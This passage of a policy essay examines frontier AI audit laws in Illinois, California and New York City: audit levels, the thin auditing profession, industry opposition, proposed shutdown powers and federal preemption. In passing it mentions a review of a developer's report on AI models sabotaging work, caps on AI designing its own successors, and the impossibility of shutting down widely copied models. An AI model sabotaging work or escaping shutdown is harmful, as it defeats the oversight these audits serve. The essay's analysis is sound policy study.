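The first two audit levels can find honest mistakes but are unlikely to catch a company that deliberately deceives its auditor. The paper recommends the first level for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The investigation at OpenAI lasted six days, shorter than even a first-level audit.

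Brundage and colleagues also argue for auditing the whole company, because an auditor can be right about one product and wrong about the company's overall risk. A developer's public chatbot may be well protected while the company uses an unreleased model with fewer safeguards internally. New York City's auditors faced a smaller version of this problem when they tested one hiring tool rather than the chain of tools an employer used. Illinois's law avoids part of the problem because the audit covers the developer's internal controls and the developer's summaries of the risks from internal use. But the law does not require auditors to state a level of assurance, so a quick review of documents and a months-long investigation could both conclude that a developer "substantially complied".

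### Can a mandate create a profession?

Industry groups object that the law cannot require auditors who do not exist. In a letter quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026), the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade groups called AI auditing "virtually non-existent". They said it lacked standard procedures, rules of professional conduct and enough resources for complex audits. Research partly supports them. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of published work on audits of complete AI systems, found that more than 66% of the audits were only concepts or proposals, and that the field had neither clearly defined auditors nor agreed standards.

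The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights finds this objection weak. Illinois's audits do not start until 2028, which leaves time to prepare, and the law gives people a reason to develop the missing expertise. The audits are also fairly modest because they do not require agreement on what makes a model safe.

New York City's audit mandate attracted auditors from several professions, but the market did not produce common standards on its own, and no authority could stop a bad auditor from working. These problems remained even though the city began enforcement about 20 months after the council passed the law. Illinois has allowed a similar period, about 18 months, between the governor's signature and the first audit year.

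Frontier auditing starts from a better position because serious organisations already do similar work. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first audits at the lowest level of their scale. But most outside evaluators still get only the access that ordinary users have, and developers sometimes do not name them in published reports.

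California is now trying to supply the standards. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the state must create its registry of AI auditors by January 2029 and that unregistered auditors may not conduct covered audits after that date. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the registry law and its companion bill because they would create a separate Californian regime while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both. The registry is due a year after Illinois's audits begin, so the first frontier audits will take place without it.

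Some opponents have made it harder to set standards for auditors. The California Chamber of Commerce objected to audits because nobody had set such standards, then opposed the bill to set them unless legislators amended it. It argued that a seven-person commission could not know enough about every industry. That argument was reasonable for a bill that covered AI in every field, but it applies much less to frontier models, where a small expert body would have to understand only a handful of companies and a few kinds of risk.

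The largest developers have moved in the other direction. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic argued in 2024 that the details of third-party testing needed several years of experimentation. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing by qualified outsiders and compared frontier models to aircraft. Large companies can afford audits more easily than small rivals can, so their support is partly self-interested. But opponents can no longer argue that the companies facing audits consider them impossible.

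### Opposition, lawsuits and repeal

Colorado's legislators delayed the duty of care in their law, faced a lawsuit over it and then removed it before it took effect. The frontier laws have had an easier start. California's took effect on schedule, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill. Political pressure in California has since been to add duties. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that after the incidents of 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new safety plans that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier.

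The resulting recommendations go well beyond SB 53. The Governor of California lists baseline standards set by the state, mandatory independent testing during training, development and deployment, and a power to order a model's immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors without human input. If legislators adopted all of these, California would judge whether safeguards are good enough, which none of the three frontier laws now provides for.

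It would also run some of the risks that defeated bills in the first wave. SB 53 passed easily partly because it affected so few companies, but the new baseline standards would apply to "all AI companies". Hospitals, landlords and small software firms helped defeat broad bills before, and they could do so again if the definition includes them. Shutdown powers have also drawn criticism. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that opponents of the vetoed bill called its shutdown requirement technically infeasible and an obstacle to open-source development, in which developers release models for anyone to run. A developer cannot shut down every copy of a model once thousands of people have it.

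A developer could also still sue, repeating xAI's free-speech argument against the duty to publish a framework. But developers write the framework themselves, so they can reduce the conflict by keeping it vague. That freedom makes the law easier to defend in court but less useful to others.

Federal preemption is the greatest threat to the frontier laws. Members of Congress have already drafted a federal replacement for them, whereas a dispute over rental scores in Colorado was never likely to lead to one. Illinois's audit requirement is especially vulnerable because Congress could end it before any auditor has signed a report. Even then, Illinois's law would have achieved something if the federal replacement included licensed auditors who judged the safeguards themselves.

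### How much the early record should count

One strong argument that the frontier laws will repeat the first wave's results is about incentives. Bullock predicts that auditors will compete to please developers because he thinks market forces will weaken any audit system, not just those for hiring software, in which the audited company pays and nobody sets the rules. Burnat and Davidson reach a similar conclusion from a model that would fit many industries. If they are right, weak audits were the normal result of New York City's design, much of which Illinois has copied.

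Brundage and colleagues draw their lessons mainly from finance, aviation, food safety and computer security, where outside checks on private companies have worked for decades despite some terrible failures. Those systems took a long time to build, and financial auditing might also have looked hopeless after its first three years. Progress often came after a disaster. The United States made drug approval mandatory before sale only after a medicine called sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937.

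*Trust but Verify* makes a more modest case for patience, describing SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws at a time when acting too early could lock in bad rules and acting too late could leave people unprotected. On that view, a low incident count or a thin framework is useful if it leads legislators to change the law. Several people who worked on the report have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the California government, so some of them now have a stake in how SB 53 turns out.

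The case for patience is persuasive only if legislators respond, and California has so far moved faster than the first wave would suggest. New York City has not amended its hiring law since 2021, despite two critical studies and a state audit, while California had recommendations for a much stronger frontier law less than 14 months after Newsom signed SB 53. The Hugging Face breach explains much of the difference, because it gave the public a single alarming event, which a biased résumé score rarely does. But Newsom's term ends in January 2027, and New York City's first algorithm bill similarly lost its main champion when James Vacca left the council just after it passed. A new governor and the legislature will have to act on the recommendations before any of them binds a developer.
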